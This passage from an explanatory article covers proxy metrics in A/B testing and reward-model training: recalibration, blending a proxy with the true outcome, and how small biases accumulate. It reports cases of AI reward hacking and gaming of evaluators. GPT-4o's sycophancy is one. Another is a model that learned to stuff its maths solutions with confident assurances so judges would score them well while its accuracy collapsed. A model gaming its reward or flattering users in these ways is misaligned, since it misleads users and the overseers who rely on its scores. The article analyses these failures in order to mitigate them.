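Even when the overall slope is zero, the score can still have a useful relation to the outcome within some groups. In the earlier example with new and experienced users, the team could keep using the score for features that only new users see.

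A single correction factor also fails when only one part of a surrogate index has drifted. If likes stop predicting retention but session counts still do, shrinking the whole index underweights sessions and still leaves some weight on likes. The team has to re-estimate the coefficients. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* makes the same point about risk models whose predictors have different effects in new data.

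However, re-estimating everything takes more data. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that recalibration performed better than refitting when updates were frequent and used only the most recent data. Refitting never did better, and often needed substantially more data to do as well. That is a good reason to try recalibration first, but the study tested predictions of patients' risk, which nobody was optimising as they would a proxy reward.

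### Optimising less, or replacing the proxy

Some proxies work well until optimisation pushes them too far. On the illustrative reward curve used earlier, the true reward peaks when the proxy reward reaches 5, so stopping there gives the highest true reward. The team has to measure the true outcome at several levels of optimisation to find that point, because the proxy reward keeps rising smoothly past it.

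If the slope has turned negative, recalibration would in principle mean launching changes that lower the score. This is unwise because engineers can lower a reaction score by hiding the thumbs-up button, without helping anyone. The negative slope comes from changes people made while trying to raise the score, and it would probably not hold if the team tried to lower the score. The team needs a different proxy, and until it has validated one, it can decide important launches by measuring retention directly.

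### Blending the proxy with the true outcome

A team that measures both effects in the same experiment doesn't have to choose between them. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes launching a change if a weighted sum of the two estimated effects is significantly above zero:

decision score = a × effect on S + (1 − a) × effect on Y

The best weights maximise the expected gain in Y from all launches. For large enough experiments, they are approximately proportional to

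(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Σ holds the variances and covariance of the true effects on S and Y across experiments, and Γ is the part of Σ that relates each effect to the effect on Y. Ω describes how much the two measures vary between users, n is the number of users in each group, and z is the significance threshold. As n grows, the noise term shrinks and all the weight moves to Y. The proxy gets more weight when the true effects on S and Y are more closely related.

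In Chou's simulations, true effects have a standard deviation of 1 on the proxy and 0.1 on the outcome, with a correlation of 0.8. The effect slope is therefore 0.08 in these units, which have nothing to do with the assistant's. The variances between users are 25 for S and 16 for Y, with a covariance of 8, and z is 1.645. Putting these values into the formula gives

a = 1.2k / (0.0036 + 0.81k), where k = 7.41 / n

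The proxy's weight falls from 93% with 1,000 users per group to 21% with 10,000 and 11% with 20,000. Even at 21%, the proxy accounts for most of the change in the score, because effects on S are typically ten times as large as effects on Y.

Suppose a test with 10,000 users per group measures a gain of 1 on the proxy and a loss of 0.05 on the outcome. The decision score is 0.21 × 1 − 0.79 × 0.05 = 0.17, with a standard error of 0.05, so the team launches. This is reasonable under the old relation between proxy and outcome, because a proxy gain of 1 predicts an outcome gain of 0.08 and the measured loss is smaller than its standard error of 0.057.

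Now let the correlation fall from 0.8 to 0.2, which cuts the slope to 0.02. The correct weight on the proxy drops from 21% to about 2%, and the same test gives a score of −0.03. A team that still uses the old weight launches the change anyway. Chou's formula for expected returns gives these total gains in Y over 100 tests of this size:

| Launch rule | Before drift | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 3.2 | 0.8 |
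| True outcome only | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Blend with the original weight | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Blend with the updated weight | – | 2.5 |

The outdated blend does much better than the proxy alone, but about a quarter worse than the outcome alone. With 1,000 users per group, it would do slightly better than the outcome alone, because the outcome is very noisy in small tests. The damage from an outdated blend therefore depends on experiment size as well as drift.

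Chou applied the method to 15 A/B tests with 50 treatment arms at Netflix, where clicks were the proxy and plays the outcome. At the median size of 5 million users per arm, the method gave clicks 52% of the weight. It gave clicks all the weight below about 2 million users per arm, and gave plays about 90% at 25 million. Blending had a higher estimated return than either measure alone at every size in the data. These estimates come from the fitted model, not from launches that followed the rule.

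Chou assumes that all experiments come independently from one distribution, and drift violates this assumption. If the team keeps re-estimating the weights, the method drops any proxy whose weight turns negative, which is a safeguard. Each finished test also supplies a new pair of effects. But the team has to observe Y during the test, which takes 60 days for 60-day retention.

A biased measure can improve an estimate if its bias is small enough. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) calls the largest acceptable bias the bias threshold. Suppose the assistant's team has a direct estimate of a retention effect with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, and an independent forecast from the proxy with a standard error of 0.1. A simple average of the two is more accurate than the direct estimate if the forecast's bias is below about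 0.69 points. For a change that adds 2 points to the score, a fall in the slope from 0.38 to 0.08 creates a bias of 0.60 points, so averaging still helps a little. For a 3-point change, the bias is 0.90 points, and the average is less accurate than the direct estimate.

*Introducing the b-value* (2026) examines how a conclusion changes as the assumed bias grows. If the direct estimate is 0.50 points and the forecast is 0.76, their average of 0.63 is statistically significant unless the forecast is more than 0.45 points too high. The forecast is too high by more than that if the true slope is below about 0.15, so a team that suspects a slope of 0.08 shouldn't count the result as significant.

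### Whether small biases accumulate

A bias that is harmless in one decision could add up over hundreds. Ting and Hung (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, two researchers at Meta, model a company that improves its product through a long series of tests. One number, x, describes the product, and the true outcome is highest at x = 0:

outcome = optimum − ½rx²

Each test proposes moving x up or down by one step, with equal probability. The company launches the change if its measured effect is significantly positive. Because measurements are noisy, some launches move x the wrong way, but moves towards the optimum are more likely to pass. When the noise is large compared with the effects, x drifts towards zero and then keeps wandering around it. Its long-run variance is

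V = α / 2θ, where θ = rφ(c) / σ

Here α is the significance level, c the matching threshold, φ the normal density and σ the standard error of a test.

Ting and Hung then consider two kinds of bias. The first shrinks every measured effect towards zero, as when analysts cap extreme values. If this reduces the noise more than it reduces the effects, the product improves faster and ends up closer to the optimum.

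A surrogate metric can have a more serious bias, because it may be highest at some other point, μ. The product then wanders around μ instead of zero. If the surrogate has γ times the signal-to-noise ratio of the true outcome, the average squared distance from the true optimum is μ² + V/γ instead of V. Using the surrogate is better in the long run if

μ² < V × (1 − 1/γ)

For example, suppose a step taken ten steps from the optimum has an effect one tenth of a test's standard error. At a 5% one-sided threshold, V is about 24, so a company that measures the true outcome typically ends up about five steps from the best product. A surrogate with four times the signal-to-noise ratio is worth using if its optimum is within 4.3 steps of the true one. Even a noiseless surrogate is not worth using if its optimum is more than 4.9 steps from the true one.

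Some bias is acceptable indefinitely, because the error stops growing once the product reaches the surrogate's own optimum. But the loss grows with the square of the bias and only in proportion to the noise-to-signal ratio. Ting and Hung conclude that companies with highly optimised products may need to put more effort into reducing bias than noise, but leave open how to balance the two in practice.

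In this model, a slope can fall as a product improves. Let the assistant's warmth be measured on a scale where the true outcome peaks at 0 and the reaction score peaks at 4, with equally curved peaks. When the assistant is much too cold, at −40, one step warmer raises the outcome by 40 units and the score by 44, a ratio of 0.91, so a validation there would have found an excellent proxy. At −4 the ratio is 0.5, and at 0 it is zero. Between 0 and 4, each step warmer raises the score and lowers the outcome.

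The main result assumes that both optima stay fixed, so drift undermines it. If the proxy's optimum starts 3 steps away and moves one step further each year, it passes the 4.3-step limit in the second year. Some proxies may have no optimum within reach. If more flattery always brings more thumbs-up, the proxy never stops rewarding it, and the bias accumulates.

Ting and Hung also assume that engineers propose changes in both directions equally often. A team that builds features to raise the proxy will mostly propose changes that favour it, and will move towards the proxy's optimum faster. Their argument is mathematical, and they don't test whether the biases at any company are small enough.

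### Three remedies in practice

In Meta's experiment with Love reactions, the moderate version gave Love a third of the reward weight used in the aggressive version. It lost much less helpfulness but also gained far fewer Love reactions. Han and colleagues saw repeated farewells only in the aggressive version, and they consider trying several weights an effective way to limit over-optimisation.

The lower weight removed about 65% of the gain in Love reactions but only about 38% of the increase in responses containing "bye". Han and colleagues say that fully preventing such behaviour remains an open problem. They suggest rewarding predicted Love reactions only when the helpfulness score is high, but did not test this. There is no retention result for the moderate version, so there is no evidence that the lower weight improved the outcome that Love reactions stood for.

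Cursor closed a loophole by counting invalid tool calls as failures. The logic is sound, because a broken call no longer scores better than a genuine attempt, but Jackson and colleagues don't give the rate of broken calls before or after the change. They did publish a chart of the editing rate over time for Cursor's other repair, which discouraged needless clarifying questions. Their A/B results cover the whole model and don't isolate the effect of either repair.

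Rolling back GPT-4o was the quickest way for OpenAI to remove the model's sycophancy. OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, late on the Sunday after the release, and began restoring the earlier version on the Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. The company didn't publish a measure of sycophancy before and after it. A rollback leaves the reward unchanged, so the next round of training could produce the same fault. It also doesn't restore the old effect slope if users have learned to distrust the product in the meantime.

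OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used that score as a reward in training GPT-5, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

This is the strongest published evidence for any of these repairs, because it includes real traffic. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and it was not compared with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had withdrawn. The sycophancy score has also become a proxy reward. If the same kind of scorer supplied both the reward and the test results, a model could have learned to avoid the flattery that the scorer detects while pleasing users in subtler ways.

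### A repaired proxy is a new proxy

Even a fully successful patch changes the effect slope. In the two-path example, the slope of 0.38 reflected both better answers and flattery. If a patch removes flattery from the score, the slope becomes 0.5, as long as flattery and answer quality vary independently. A team that keeps using 0.38 will reject some worthwhile changes. If the patch removes only the obvious flattery, the slope depends on how quickly the model learns the subtler kind during training, which can't be determined from past experiments.

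If the team has kept the conversations from old experiments, it can first check a patch by recalculating the patched score for those experiments. This is quick because the retention results already exist. The check can rule out a useless patch, but it can't show that a patch will keep working, since the old experiments contain few examples of whatever the next model will exploit. A team that tries ten patches on the same experiments and keeps the best will also overestimate that patch's slope, so it has to validate the patch on new experiments, as it would any other proxy.

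### Using several proxies

Schultzberg recommends using more than one proxy. He argues that if the proxies differ enough and each still correlates with the long-term outcome, a team is unlikely to over-optimise one without harming the others. For instance, a larger thumbs-up button would raise reactions but not the share of users who finish their task.

How much this helps depends on whether the proxies make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study the average of several models that judge responses. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

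J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6, ten are worth 1.8, and no number is worth more than 2.

Afrin and Shihab also derive an upper limit on how far a selected response's score is expected to exceed its quality. When a system picks the highest-scoring of K candidates and errors are normally distributed, the limit is √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the error averaged across judges. With a standard error of 1 point per judge and 100 candidates, the limit is 3.0 points for one judge, 2.4 for four correlated judges and 2.1 for an unlimited number.

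Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. If every judge gives flattering answers 2 points too many, the scores look the same as if those answers were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't distinguish these cases without further assumptions, so the team needs some outside measure of quality. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) had already found that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the models in a group made similar errors. Groups did better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

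Several proxies failed together in an experiment with school mathematics problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) rewarded a small language model according to how confidently an evaluator answered "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. At first the model evaluated its own answers, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to fill its solutions with assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

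Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the judgements of four evaluators, the model itself and three others. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the model found wording that most of the evaluators accepted. When they instead showed the single evaluator the true answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and it declined only slightly when they did so for 1%. But in mathematics the true answer is available immediately, so the result may not carry over to an outcome that takes 60 days to measure.

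A combination of several proxies is also harder to explain than a single one. A team can see why a reaction score rose by 2 points, but it may not know what to do when a weighted index of six measures rises by 0.3. Schultzberg advises companies to show product teams the components of such an index and to track each one separately. An overall gain is suspect if only one component improves.

Requiring every proxy to improve would guard against this, but it would also reject some good changes. If each of three independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, all three will detect it only 51% of the time. It may be better to choose changes using one proxy and to investigate if any of the others clearly falls, although this would still miss a fault that raises all of them.
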